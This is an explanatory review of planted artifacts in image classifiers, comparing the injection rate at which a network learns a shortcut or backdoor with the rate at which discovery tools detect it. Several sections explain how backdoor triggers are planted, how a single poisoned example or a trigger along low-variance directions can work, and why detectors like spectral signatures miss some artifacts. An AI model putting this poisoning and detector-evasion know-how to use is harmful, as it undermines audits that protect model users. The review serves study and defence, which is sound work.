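# How often an artifact must appear before a network learns it and before tools detect it

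## Planted artifacts, injection rates and the two thresholds

An image classifier, usually a neural network, learns from labelled pictures how to label new ones. Training favours any feature that predicts the labels in the training data, even one with no proper connection to the task. Such a feature is called an *artifact*. For example, classifiers have recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and a network meant to find pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on markers that differed from hospital to hospital. Artifacts are also commonly called spurious correlations, shortcuts and confounders. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a field in which each group has its own vocabulary and mostly cites its own work.

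Researchers study artifacts under controlled conditions by planting a known mark in a known number of training images, training a network on them and testing whether the network uses the mark. They then test whether a tool can find the mark when its user does not know what to look for. The network ignores the mark below some injection rate (the share of images that carry it), and the tool misses it below some rate, which may be different. If networks learn artifacts at rates well below those at which tools detect them, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a network has not learned any.

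### A coloured square on pictures of dogs

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, ran a simple version of the experiment. They kept only the dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They pasted a coloured square in the lower-right corner of some of the dog pictures and left the labels unchanged. They then trained a small network from scratch on these images and repeated the procedure for 17 proportions of patched dogs, from none to all.

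The square is a *planted artifact*, meaning that the experimenters added it and so know its position, form and frequency. The *injection rate* is the share of training examples that carry it. Bacha and George state the rate as a share of the dog class, which is three times the share of the whole dataset if the three classes are equally large. *Correlation strength* measures how well the artifact predicts the target class, as the share of examples with the artifact that have that class's label. Only dog examples carry the square, so its correlation strength is 100% at every injection rate above zero.

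*Salience* is how conspicuous the square is, given its size, contrast or spread. *Availability* is how easily a given network extracts it, regardless of how well it predicts the label. An artifact can be low in one but not the other. For example, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks that relied on a blur of the image background, which they class as a non-visible signal.

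Bacha and George tested whether their network had learned the square by pasting it on test pictures of ships, which never carried it in training. Only the square changes, so if the network now predicts "dog", the square is the cause. *Reliance* is the change in the network's predictions when someone adds or removes only the artifact. The *learning threshold* is the lowest injection rate or correlation strength at which reliance exceeds a stated level.

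A *discovery method* is a procedure meant to find artifacts that its user has not named in advance. Its *detection threshold* is the lowest injection rate or correlation strength at which it finds an artifact with stated success and false-alarm rates.

### Why researchers plant artifacts

Nobody knows for certain which natural artifacts a dataset contains. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) wanted to check a discovery method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so they looked through about a hundred of the classes and decided by eye which ones held an artifact. They put "ground truth" in quotation marks because it rested on their subjective understanding of the pictures. Even when everyone agrees on an artifact, someone has to annotate every image to learn how often it appears. Measuring how much a network relies on the artifact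 is harder still, because one cannot remove a bare torso from a photograph of swimming trunks without changing the rest of the picture.

A correlation between a pattern and a label in the training data does not show that a model relies on the pattern. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86). In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether models use such patterns by editing them out of the sentences and checking whether the predictions changed. Of ten patterns that had passed their statistical tests, the language model BERT relied on nine and the closely related RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data.

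Researchers can also select images instead of altering them. *SpurBreast* (2025) assembled training sets of breast MRI scans in which the tumour-positive images all had one property and the tumour-negative images all had another. Selection keeps the artifact natural and lets researchers set how strongly it correlates with the label, but it works only for recorded properties. Planting doesn't require such records, but a pasted square is cruder than many natural artifacts, so a threshold for squares may not hold for scanner types or tissue stains.

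### Rate, count and correlation

The full CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images in ten equal classes. If 100 images of one class get the patch and no other image does, the absolute count is 100, and the patch is on 0.2% of the dataset and 2% of the class. Its correlation strength is 100%, because every image with the patch belongs to that class.

Yet the Pearson correlation between carrying the patch and belonging to the class is only about 0.13. For an artifact that occurs in a single class the formula is

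r = √[ a(1 − c) / (c(1 − a)) ],

where a is the share of the dataset that carries the artifact and c the share that belongs to the class. With a = 0.002 and c = 0.1 this gives 0.134. The value is low because Pearson's measure works in both directions. The patch settles the class, but its absence settles almost nothing, since 4,900 of the 5,000 images in the class lack it too. The table applies the same arithmetic to other cases.

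| Patched images | Share of dataset | Share of class | Correlation strength | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, all in the class | 0.02% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.04 |
| 100, all in the class | 0.2% | 2% | 100% | 0.13 |
| 1,000, all in the class | 2% | 20% | 100% | 0.43 |
| 5,000, all in the class | 10% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 100 in the class, 100 elsewhere | 0.4% | 2% | 50% | 0.08 |

A "weak correlation" may mean a rare artifact that predicts the class perfectly or a frequent one that predicts it badly, and a network may well treat the two differently. Correlation strength also needs to be compared with the base rate, because a patch spread evenly over ten equally sized classes has a correlation strength of 10% but carries no information about the class.

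Papers use words like "rate" and "ratio" for several of these quantities. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) planted patterns in a set number of images, starting from one, always in one class and with the labels unchanged. Their mathematical model instead uses "spurious frequency", a share of all data. In *Cluster Paths* (2025), the rate is the share of all cat and dog pictures that get a patch agreeing with their class (red for cats, blue for dogs), and it is 90%. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) has a "poisoning ratio" of 98%. In one of its tasks, recognising blond hair in portraits with the person's gender as the artifact, this is the share of training images in which gender agrees with the label. It is not an injection rate, because every portrait already has some value of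 that attribute.

Some benchmarks deliberately fix the injection rate. In Decoy-MNIST and DecoyDERM, which both appear in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), every image has a small patch, and only the patch's colour correlates with the label. The strength of that correlation can vary while the injection rate stays at 100%.

Ravuru and Srivastava, working with text, give the clearest published separation of the two quantities. They compute coverage, the probability of a pattern given the label, and precision, the probability of the label given the pattern. For a planted patch, coverage is the share of the class that contains the patch, and precision is the strength of the patch's correlation with the label. Readers can't properly compare a study with others if it reports only one of these and omits the dataset size.

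### Clever Hans artifacts and backdoors

The square on the dogs is a *Clever Hans artifact* because it appears on correctly labelled examples of one class, and the network can use it alongside the proper features. The name comes from a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. With a *backdoor*, the person planting the artifact has usually changed the labels of the examples that carry it to a target class, so that the artifact overrides the proper features. For example, pasting the square on ships and automobiles and relabelling them all as dogs plants a backdoor.

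The difference affects learning because the network can recognize a dog with a square from the dog itself. When a ship with a square is labeled "dog", the square is the only part of the image that fits the label.

How an artifact is planted also affects whether tools detect it, as Anders and colleagues found by adding the same grey patch of three by three pixels to CIFAR-10 images in two ways. In the Clever Hans version, they put the patch on 25% of the airplanes. In the backdoor version, they put it on 10% of all images and changed those images' labels to "airplane". They then applied Spectral Signature, a published backdoor detector. It takes the network's internal activations for all images labelled "airplane", finds the direction in which they vary most, and scores each image by how far out it lies along that direction. The scores separated patched from unpatched images perfectly in the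 backdoor version, with an area under the ROC curve of 1.0, but in the Clever Hans version the area was barely above 0.5, the value for guessing.

Anders and colleagues attribute the contrast to the detector picking up odd images rather than the patch. A truck relabelled "airplane" is unusual for that class, whereas an airplane with a patch is not. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in rate. The Clever Hans patch is on a quarter of the airplanes, which is 1,250 images or 2.5% of the data, while the backdoor affects 5,000 images, about half of all those then labelled "airplane". They also report the networks' accuracy on unpatched images (49.1% and 46.6%) but not their reliance on the patch, so it is unclear how much the Clever Hans network used it, if at all. The experiment does establish that success against backdoors does not predict success against Clever Hans artifacts.

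### Two published measures of reliance

Yang and colleagues measure how much a network relies on a pattern by adding the pattern to each test image and comparing the probability the network gives to the target class before and after. Their *spurious score* is the share of test images for which that probability rises by more than a margin ε. They set ε to one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for ten classes, and say that other margins led to similar conclusions.

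Adebayo and colleagues also use the term "spurious score", but for a stricter measure. They start with images that lack the artifact and that the network does not assign to the target class. The score is the share of these images that switch to the target class when the artifact is added. They call a network "spurious" if its score is above 0.85, and "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for every class and each of the three artifacts they tested.

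The same network can score very differently on the two scales. Suppose a picture of a ship gets a probability of 0.80 for "ship" and 0.05 for "dog", and adding the square changes these to 0.60 and 0.30. Yang and colleagues would count this picture because the probability of "dog" has risen by 0.25, but Adebayo and colleagues would not, because the answer is still "ship". If all test pictures of classes other than dog behaved like this, the network would score about 0.9 on the first scale and zero on the second. The first score could hardly reach 1.0, because the probability of "dog" cannot rise by another 0.1 in dog pictures where it is already above 0.9. For the same network and patch, a learning threshold based on probability shifts will therefore tend to be lower than one based on changed answers.

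Adebayo and colleagues chose their cut-offs to separate networks that clearly relied on an artifact from networks that clearly did not, so that they could test explanation tools on both. A network with a score of 0.5 belongs to neither group. Networks trained close to a learning threshold would probably also fall between the cut-offs.

Adding the artifact and withholding it are also different tests. Bacha and George found that as the injection rate rose, the network quickly began to classify ships with the square as dogs, but it still recognised dogs without the square until nearly all training dogs had it. Someone who only checked accuracy on dogs without the square would have put the learning threshold far too high.

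Both scores need a baseline. Yang and colleagues report that their stronger patterns lowered accuracy even in networks that had never seen them in training, because such patterns disturb the picture. This disturbance may account for part of a high score. Separating it from learning requires applying the same test to several *clean* networks, trained on the same data without the planted artifact. Each must start from a different random starting point, since training runs differ by chance.

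### Detection as a chain of events

Discovery methods differ in what they show users. Some produce an *attribution map*, which marks how much each part of an input contributed to the network's output, or sort many such maps into clusters. Others search for an *error group* (also called a slice or blind spot), a set of examples that share a property and on which the model does worse than elsewhere. More recent methods use a *sparse dictionary*, a learned set of directions in the network's internal activity, only a few of which are active for any one input. These dictionaries often come from a sparse autoencoder. For any of these methods, three things must happen before anyone can say that it found the artifact.

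To detect an artifact, an attribution method must isolate it. Bacha and George show how this can fail in a second experiment, where they added a red square to training pictures of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square and misclassified sheep without it as cows. When they applied Grad-CAM, a widely used attribution method, to one of these mistakes, the map highlighted the sheep. It could not highlight the square because the picture didn't contain one. Delzer and Bender note more generally that a few sensible-looking maps cannot rule out that a network has learned an artifact, because not every input contains it.

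The method must also rank the artifact high enough for someone to look at it. In the ImageNet class "swimming trunks", Anders and colleagues sorted the attribution maps into 32 clusters and ordered these by how far they stood apart from the rest. The first two clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks, and the artifact, men's bare upper bodies, came third. A user who inspects only the first two clusters per class would miss it.

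Finally, someone must recognise the artifact. Adebayo and colleagues gave this task to human reviewers, some of whom knew nothing of the artifact, and a section below covers the difficulties they had. A language model can also do the reviewing. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the model looks at rows of chest X-rays on which a warm overlay marks where one feature of a sparse autoencoder is active. It then rates the feature from 0 (real evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (clearly spurious). Its instructions list many likely artifacts, including chest drains, image borders and burned-in text. The list is sensible in practice, but it gives the model a good idea of what to look for, which some of the human reviewers did not have.

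Losses at each step multiply. If a method isolates the patch in 80% of runs and ranks it among the clusters that people read in 70% of those, and a reviewer recognises it in 60% of what is left, the patch is found in about a third of all runs. A study that measures only the isolating step will therefore report a lower detection threshold than an auditor could achieve. Some detection studies start with an artifact that is already known. Bacha and George, for example, test whether their method points to the square by starting from ship images on which they have just pasted it. This fairly tests whether the method locates a known artifact, but an auditor who does not know about the square has no such images.

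### Cut-offs and false alarms

Both thresholds depend on the chosen cutoffs as well as on the network or the tool. Suppose a network's spurious score is 0.2 with 20 patched images, 0.5 with 100 and 0.9 with 500. Its learning threshold is 20 images if a score of 0.1 is enough, and 500 if the score has to pass 0.85. Ravuru and Srivastava's detection pipeline keeps a pattern only if it occurs in a minimum number of examples, has an odds ratio above a set floor and passes a test that limits the rate of false discoveries. It therefore cannot report a pattern rarer than the minimum, whatever the model has learned from it. An optional filter also removes patterns that cover too much of a class, because these probably define the class. With that filter on, raising the injection rate can make an artifact disappear from the results again, so the method may have a highest working rate as well as a lowest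 one.

Pairing a lenient criterion for learning with a strict one for detection can therefore create a gap between the two thresholds. A lenient criterion for detection and a strict one for learning can just as easily reverse it. For example, a tool that flags every image corner as suspicious will "find" a corner patch at any injection rate, including zero.

Only false alarms expose such a tool, and they should be counted on clean networks. These networks lack the planted artifact but may have learned others, so a tool that flags a watermark already present in the original photographs may be right. A report of the planted artifact itself in a network that does not use it is unambiguously a false alarm. Adebayo and colleagues built a measure for this case that compares explanations from normal and spurious networks on the same marked images. Attribution maps did poorly on it because they tended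 to highlight a hospital tag whether or not the network relied on it.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) audits text preferences and reports the kind of results that a detection threshold requires. The researchers hid a planted token in two forms, and the audit flagged both. It flagged neither of the two controls, which contained no artifact, and none of the 112 criteria that the researchers regarded as genuine marks of quality. But the statistical tests picked out only 6 of the 68 criteria that the researchers had recorded as nuisances, and dealing with the rest required a separate blind judgement of each criterion's meaning.

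## What mathematical models predict about learning and detection

Most mathematical work on artifact learning uses linear models, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. Image classifiers are far more complicated, but linear models can be solved exactly, so researchers can see which quantities determine each threshold. In these models, reliance on an artifact begins with the first planted example, and a conspicuous artifact needs very few examples to be learned. The detection threshold can be higher or lower than the learning threshold, depending on how the rest of the data varies.

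### A linear model of a rare artifact

Yang and colleagues model a task with two equally frequent classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each example has two blocks of coordinates. The core block contains the proper features, which point in opposite directions in the two classes. The artifact block averages zero, except in a fraction γ of the positive class, where it contains a fixed pattern. Both blocks also contain random noise. Yang and colleagues introduce γ as a share of all data but formally define it as a share of the positive class, so the artifact appears in a share q = γ/2 of the whole dataset.

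They fit a linear regression to this distribution and ask how far its output moves when someone adds the artifact to an example. They call this the prediction difference. Write s for the length of the artifact pattern, v for the noise variance in its block, c for the length of the core pattern and u for the noise variance in the core block. Solving their equations gives

prediction difference = D₀qR / [1 + qR(1 − 2q + qD₀)],

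where R = s²/v is the artifact's signal-to-noise ratio and D₀ = u/(u + c²). D₀ measures how much the core features leave unexplained. A regression that uses only the core features gives positive examples an average output of 1 − D₀, when it should give 1.

The formula printed in the paper differs slightly, with the artifact's squared length in two places where the paper's own equations give the core pattern's. The corrected formula supports the paper's conclusion more strongly, because its initial slope keeps growing in proportion to s² as the artifact grows, while the printed formula's initial slope levels off.

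The table gives the corrected formula's results for a case where u = c², so D₀ is 0.5 and the core features alone classify 84% of examples correctly. The two labels are 2 apart, which is the scale for judging the differences.

| Share of the positive class with the artifact (γ) | Prediction difference, R = 10 | Prediction difference, R = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| 0.4% | 0.01 | 0.25 |
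| 2% | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.11 | 1.97 |

With the clearer artifact, the prediction difference reaches half of D₀ when 0.4% of the class carries the artifact. It then flattens near D₀ and climbs again as γ approaches 100%, because the absence of the artifact is by then evidence for the negative class. Yang and colleagues describe the steep first rise as a phase transition at γ = 0 and estimate that it ends when γ is on the order of v/s².

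The curve is steep there but continuous, and the artifact affects the regression at every rate above zero. The learning threshold therefore depends entirely on the cut-off the researcher picks. A linear model also shifts every example by the same amount, so the spurious score, which is the fraction of examples that shift by more than a margin, can only be 0 or 1. With a margin of 0.1 on the label scale and R = 500, the score jumps from 0 to 1 at γ = 0.1%.

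The same equations may explain Bacha and George's results with a coloured square. The square made ships look like dogs even when a low share of training dogs had it, but dogs without it stayed recognisable until nearly all training dogs had it. With R = 500 and D₀ = 0.5, the average negative example with the artifact is classified as positive once γ reaches about 9%, while the average positive example without the artifact is classified correctly until γ reaches about 67%. If the core features are much better (D₀ = 0.1), both changes happen at a γ close to 95%. A test that counts changed answers would then find almost nothing at low rates, even though the prediction difference would already have risen and levelled off.

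### Weight decay and input noise

Weight decay is a common training penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights, with strength λ. Statisticians call it ridge or ℓ2 regularisation. In the model of Yang and colleagues, it effectively replaces v with v + λ and u with u + λ.

The first replacement lowers the artifact's signal-to-noise ratio, so the regression needs more examples before it uses the artifact. The second makes the core features fit less well and leaves more for the artifact to explain. The injection rate determines which effect is larger. With u, v and c² equal to 1 and s² equal to 500, as in the right-hand column of the table, setting λ to 1 lowers the prediction difference from 0.25 to 0.22 at γ = 0.4% but raises it from 0.52 to 0.66 at γ = 10%. Weight decay thus reduces reliance on a rare artifact but can increase reliance on a frequent one. This fits Yang and colleagues'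 finding that weight decay helps only in certain ranges, one of which combines a rare artifact, a high signal-to-noise ratio and little noise in the core features.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but the quantity D₀ reconciles the two results. The paper proves that, in its linear model, regression without regularisation learns no spurious correlation and ridge regularisation introduces some. When the core features have no noise and λ is zero, D₀ is also zero, so there is nothing left for the artifact to explain, however often it appears. Any positive λ then shrinks the core weights, which leaves an error that the artifact can partly reduce.

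When the experimenter changes the labels, the share of examples altered seems to matter more than regularisation. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) analyses regression on random data in which a share of the negative examples carry an added signal and a flipped label. The signal's effect on new examples rises with that share and falls with regularisation, but the share matters far more.

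Adding random noise to the inputs raises u and v directly, so noise of variance λ leads to the same fitted weights as weight decay of strength λ. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, noise reduces accuracy more than weight decay does, because the test examples also contain the noise. They also tried both methods on real networks. A well-chosen strength lowered the spurious score with little loss of accuracy, but neither method completely removed the learned correlation.

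### The injection rate at which half the effect appears

A simpler calculation separates the quantities that matter. It is an original illustration using ordinary regression algebra, not a published result.

Suppose a predictor has already learned the core features. Its *residual* on an example is the label minus the prediction. One further coordinate, z, responds to the artifact. It averages s in the examples with the artifact and zero in the others, with noise of variance v in both. A share q of the whole dataset carries the artifact. Let D be the mean residual of examples with the artifact minus the mean residual of those without it. Now regress the residual on z:

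- The covariance between z and the residual is q(1 − q)sD.
- The variance of z is v + q(1 − q)s².
- The slope of the regression is the first divided by the second.
- Adding the artifact to an example raises z by s, so it shifts the prediction by s times the slope.

The shift is therefore

D · k/(k + 1), with k = q(1 − q)s²/v.

The number k is the ratio of the variance that the artifact adds along its own direction to the existing noise variance in that direction. The regression learns 9% of the full effect D at k = 0.1, 50% at k = 1, and 90% at k = 9. For a rare artifact, 1 − q is almost 1, so the regression learns half the effect near q = v/s². If the artifact's squared size is 10,000 times the noise variance, that happens when the artifact appears in about 0.01% of the dataset, or 5 images in 50,000.

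The model of Yang and colleagues fits the core features and the artifact together. When the artifact is rare (small q), their corrected solution reduces to the same expression, with D₀ in place of D, so the two-step shortcut changes the result little. The shortcut becomes inaccurate when the artifact is frequent, because the regression then starts to move weight away from the core features.

Other theories give similar results. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) finds that three factors determine how well a backdoor works: the share of poisoned data, the direction and size of the trigger (the planted artifact), and the distribution of the clean data. These correspond closely to q, s and v. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) studies kernel regression, a nonlinear method that bases its predictions on how similar a new input is to the training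 examples. There too, the effect of near-identical planted examples first grows in proportion to their number, then levels off.

### Correct labels and changed labels

The injection rate appears only in k, but the size of the effect also depends on D, which differs greatly between Clever Hans artifacts and backdoors.

Suppose the core predictor gives a typical dog picture a score of 0.95 for "dog", where the label is 1, so a dog picture with the square has a residual of 0.05. If pictures without the square have a mean residual near zero, D is about 0.05. If someone instead adds the square to a ship picture and changes its label to "dog", the core predictor gives it a score of perhaps 0.02 for "dog", so its residual is 0.98 and D is almost 20 times as large.

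Both artifacts reach half of their full effect at the same rate. But if the learning threshold is a shift of 0.1, the backdoor reaches it at k = 0.11 and the Clever Hans artifact never does, even when it appears on every second dog. Thresholds from backdoor experiments therefore cannot replace thresholds from experiments with correct labels.

D also depends on which images carry the artifact. It is larger if the patched dogs are blurred or half hidden and the core predictor gives them a score of only 0.6. An experimenter who plants the artifact on randomly chosen dogs will measure a smaller effect than someone who studies a natural artifact that occurs on difficult images.

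### Size, direction and the case of a single example

Doubling an artifact's size quadruples the variance it adds, so the artifact reaches half its effect at a quarter of the rate. This holds only if the test uses the artifact at its training size. The regression's weight on z is the shift divided by s. As s grows, the shift levels off near D, so the weight, which is greatest at k = 1, eventually falls. A test with an artifact of fixed size will therefore show less reliance after training on a very large artifact than on a moderate one.

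In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study backdoors in a broad family of linear classifiers, including logistic regression. They prove that as the trigger in training gets stronger while the test trigger stays fixed, the classifier's weight along the trigger rises to a single peak and then declines, and so does the success of the attack. They saw the same pattern in ResNet-18, a standard deep network, after training it on two classes of CIFAR-10 with a two-by-two-pixel corner mark on 5% of the training images. Researchers who vary an artifact's salience in training but not in the test could mistake this decline for a failure to learn.

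The trigger's direction also matters. Flynn and colleagues find that a trigger of a given size works best along the direction in which the clean data vary least, which is the direction with the smallest v in the formula for k. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks* similarly finds that the best direction is the one in which the density of the clean data falls off fastest. Two marks of equal contrast may therefore have very different learning thresholds. The regression needs only a few examples to separate a mark from noise if natural pictures hardly ever vary in that mark's direction.

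A single planted example can be enough. With one example among n, q is 1/n, so k reaches 1 when s² is about n times v. For 50,000 images, the artifact must be about 224 times as large as the typical noise along its direction. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poisoned example can suffice for linear models and for a class of simple neural networks.

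The same paper summarises earlier theory that gives much weaker guarantees at low rates. In one result, the bound on a poisoned model's error on images with the trigger scales with L/ρ, where L is the average loss on the poisoned training data and ρ is the share of poisoned examples. The bound weakens as ρ falls because the average loss can be low even when the loss on a small group is high. If L is 0.001 and the group makes up 1% of the data, its average loss is at most 0.1. If the group makes up 0.01%, the limit is 10, which guarantees nothing. Such bounds show when a model must have learned the artifact, but they don't show that it ignores a rarer one.

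### Why detection can require a higher rate

The regression in the illustration uses the labels, so it compares the artifact only with the noise along the artifact's own direction. A discovery method that does not use labels has to find that direction among all the others, so the artifact must stand out from every other way the images vary.

Principal component analysis is the simplest example. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. Suppose an auditor inspects the first twenty components. The variance along the artifact's direction is v + q(1 − q)s², and the artifact enters the top twenty when this variance exceeds t, the twentieth-largest variance in the natural data.

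With s² = 10,000, v = 1 and t = 100, the regression learns half the effect when q is near 0.01%, or 5 images in a dataset of 50,000. The artifact enters the top twenty components only when q(1 − q) × 10,000 exceeds 99, which happens just above q = 1%, or 500 images in the same dataset.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- D stays fixed as the injection rate changes.
- The regression has no weight decay or other regularisation.
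- The artifact's direction is at right angles to the main directions of natural variation, and the artifact occurs independently of them.
- The dataset is large enough for measured variances to equal the true ones.

The artifact's size barely affects the ratio between the two rates, because a larger artifact lowers both by about the same factor. For rare artifacts, s² cancels out and the ratio is about (t − v)/v, which is 99 here. The gap arises because the data naturally vary much less along the artifact's direction than along others. An artifact along a direction that already varies a lot, such as overall brightness, would produce a smaller gap or none.

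The ratio depends on the cut-offs. Requiring 90% of the full effect raises the learning threshold to 0.09%, and requiring 99% raises it to 1%, the same as the detection threshold. The auditor can also lower the detection threshold by inspecting more components. If the two-hundredth-largest natural variance is 5, someone who inspects 200 components would find the artifact at about 0.04%, but would have to recognise it among up to 199 components of ordinary variation.

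Clustering methods use their own criteria for what stands out, which a later section covers. A similar problem arises with them when the artifact's effect is small compared with natural differences in the data.

### When detection needs a lower rate than learning

The order can also be reversed. Suppose the data are *white noise*, meaning that they vary by the same amount v in every direction, and the artifact is the only exception. No natural direction then varies more than the artifact's, and the main obstacle is chance. In a finite sample, some directions always appear to vary more than others, and the artifact's direction has to vary more than the largest of these chance variations.

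Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked out exactly when this happens. An eigenvalue here is the variance along a principal component. In units of v, the true variance along the artifact's direction is 1 + k. They show that the largest measured variance separates from the rest only if the true one exceeds 1 + √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of samples. In the terms used above, the artifact becomes visible when

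k > √(d/n).

The regression learns half the artifact's effect at k = 1. This threshold coincides with the detection threshold when the number of features, d, equals the number of images, n. When images greatly outnumber features, the artifact becomes detectable before the regression learns half its effect. With 50,000 images and 500 features, √(d/n) is 0.1, so the artifact becomes detectable at about a tenth of the rate at which the regression learns half its effect. If s² is 100 times v, the artifact becomes detectable when it appears in 0.1% of images, or 50, and the regression learns half its effect at 1%, or roughly 500.

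The change at the threshold is abrupt but small. In the same example, the largest measured variance of pure noise is about 1.21 in units of v. An artifact with k = 0.05 leaves this value unchanged. An artifact with k = 0.2 raises it to 1.26, which is a clear difference to someone who knows the largest variance to expect from noise alone. However, the corresponding direction still contains some noise and may not look much like the artifact.

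Baik and colleagues proved the result for complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions, and they conjectured the same critical value for real-valued data. A planted artifact is not Gaussian, since each image either has it or lacks it, so the exact numbers in the example may not apply to images. The example still shows that theory does not determine which of the two thresholds is lower.

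A third case, between these two, is an auditor who has a trusted set of images without the artifact. The auditor can measure the natural variance in every direction and divide by it, which makes the clean data resemble white noise. The artifact then has to stand out from chance fluctuations instead of from the natural variation in backgrounds, lighting and poses. This works only if the trusted set is large and comes from the same source as the suspect data, because any other difference between the two would stand out as well.

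### Detection in a network's learned features

An auditor can also analyse a network's internal activity instead of the pixels. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the backdoor detector that failed on Anders and colleagues' Clever Hans patch. In their analysis, the main principal component separates poisoned from clean images almost completely if the squared distance between the two groups' means is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the share of poisoned images among those with a given label, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance in every direction in both groups.

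Rearranging the condition gives ε ≥ 6σ²/s². This threshold again falls with the square of the artifact's size, but it depends on the variance in the data's most variable direction rather than in the artifact's direction. With s² = 10,000, the threshold is 0.06% for a class whose variance is 1 in every direction and 6% for a class whose variance reaches 100 in some direction. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so detection may succeed at lower rates. Tran and colleagues describe the constant 6 as somewhat arbitrary.

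The researchers found that the method did not work on raw pixels, even when they trained without shifting and flipping the images. The signal was strong enough for the method to work in the network's later layers. In one test, they added marked cars, labelled "cat", to the real cats. The largest singular value, which measures the spread along the main component, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second-largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. Their explanation is that training amplifies the mark because the mark alone strongly indicates the label.

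Learning can therefore make an artifact easier to detect, and s and v in the pixels do not determine the detection threshold in the features. But the amplification should be weaker for a Clever Hans artifact, because the dog already accounts for most of the label, D is small, and training gains little by strengthening the square. This may partly explain why the detector failed on the patched airplanes.

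### What an inspection of random images can find

The simplest way to find an artifact is to look at the training images. If a fraction q of them contain the artifact, a random sample of m images includes at least one that does with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. A 95% chance of including one requires a sample of about 3/q images.

| Share of dataset with the artifact | Chance that 100 random images include it | Images needed for a 95% chance |
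|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 63% | about 300 |
| 10% | over 99.9% | about 30 |

Looking at one class at a time reduces the work only if the auditor knows which class to check. If the artifact appears in 0.1% of the images in a dataset with ten equal classes, and always in the same class, it appears in 1% of that class's images. Checking about 300 images from that class is then enough, but checking all ten classes still takes about 3,000.

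These figures are for a sample that includes the artifact at least once, and the auditor may well not notice it. An auditor who notices it only half the time needs about twice as many images. One picture with a small square in the corner also doesn't reveal a pattern. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample needs about 4,700 images for a 95% chance of including at least two. Discovery methods try to reduce these numbers by showing the suspicious images first, so random inspection is a useful baseline for judging them.

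Auditors often have a separate audit set rather than the training data. If no image in that set carries the artifact, inspecting the set cannot reveal it, and the model's accuracy there can look excellent. This can happen when a hospital tests a model on its own scans and the artifact is a marker that only other hospitals use.

Methods that examine the model instead of the images can sometimes get around this. In some of the experiments in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, the defender has only clean images and the poisoned network. Granziol calculated the change to the input pixels along which the network's loss curved most sharply, and at high enough poisoning rates the result showed a recognisable version of the planted mark. In the theory behind the method, this curvature grows with the square of the artifact's effect on the prediction, so a weak effect leaves a much weaker trace. For linear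 models, Granziol finds no built-in delay between learning and detection, but in some nonlinear models the artifact can have a large effect and leave almost no trace. The deep networks in the experiments did show a delay.

### Limits of the linear theory

Yang and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their analysis carries over to neural networks. Linear models start with fixed features, one of which is the artifact. A network has to construct its features from pixels, and a coloured square may be easy to extract and a faint texture difficult, even if both have the same s and v. The linear theory therefore does not cover availability. The section on correlation strength, salience and availability discusses kernel models, which account for some of these differences.

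In a network, D also changes during training. At first the core features explain little and every patched dog has a large residual, so the square can gain influence early. Later the network may fit almost every training image, which leaves the square little to explain. A large network can also memorise individual images, so it may fit a mislabelled ship without using the square. A calculation with a fixed D cannot predict which of these happens first.

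Most of the formulas above also assume enough data to estimate every weight accurately. Flynn and colleagues studied logistic regression on two CIFAR-10 classes, with roughly one input dimension for every three training images, and calculated that about a fifth of the variance in the classifier's score came from estimation noise. Theories that assume unlimited data leave this noise out. Rare artifacts make the problem worse. With ten patched images, D is an average over ten residuals, so another random choice of ten could give a noticeably different value. Experiments near the learning threshold therefore need repeated runs with different selections of images and different random starting points.

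## How many planted examples a network needs

To find a learning threshold, researchers plant the same artifact in more and more training images until the network's predictions change. Yang and colleagues published the first systematic count of this kind in 2022. They used CIFAR-10 and two collections of 60,000 small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). They kept all labels correct and the correlation strength at 100%.

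### Seven patterns on three datasets

Three of the seven patterns were small marks of increasing strength. Another three were random noise over the whole picture, with fixed pixel values between zero and 25%, 50% or 100% of full brightness. The seventh looked like the digit one, which made it possible to test an artifact that resembles the proper features of another class. Yang and colleagues added each pattern to the picture's pixel values and capped the results at full brightness.

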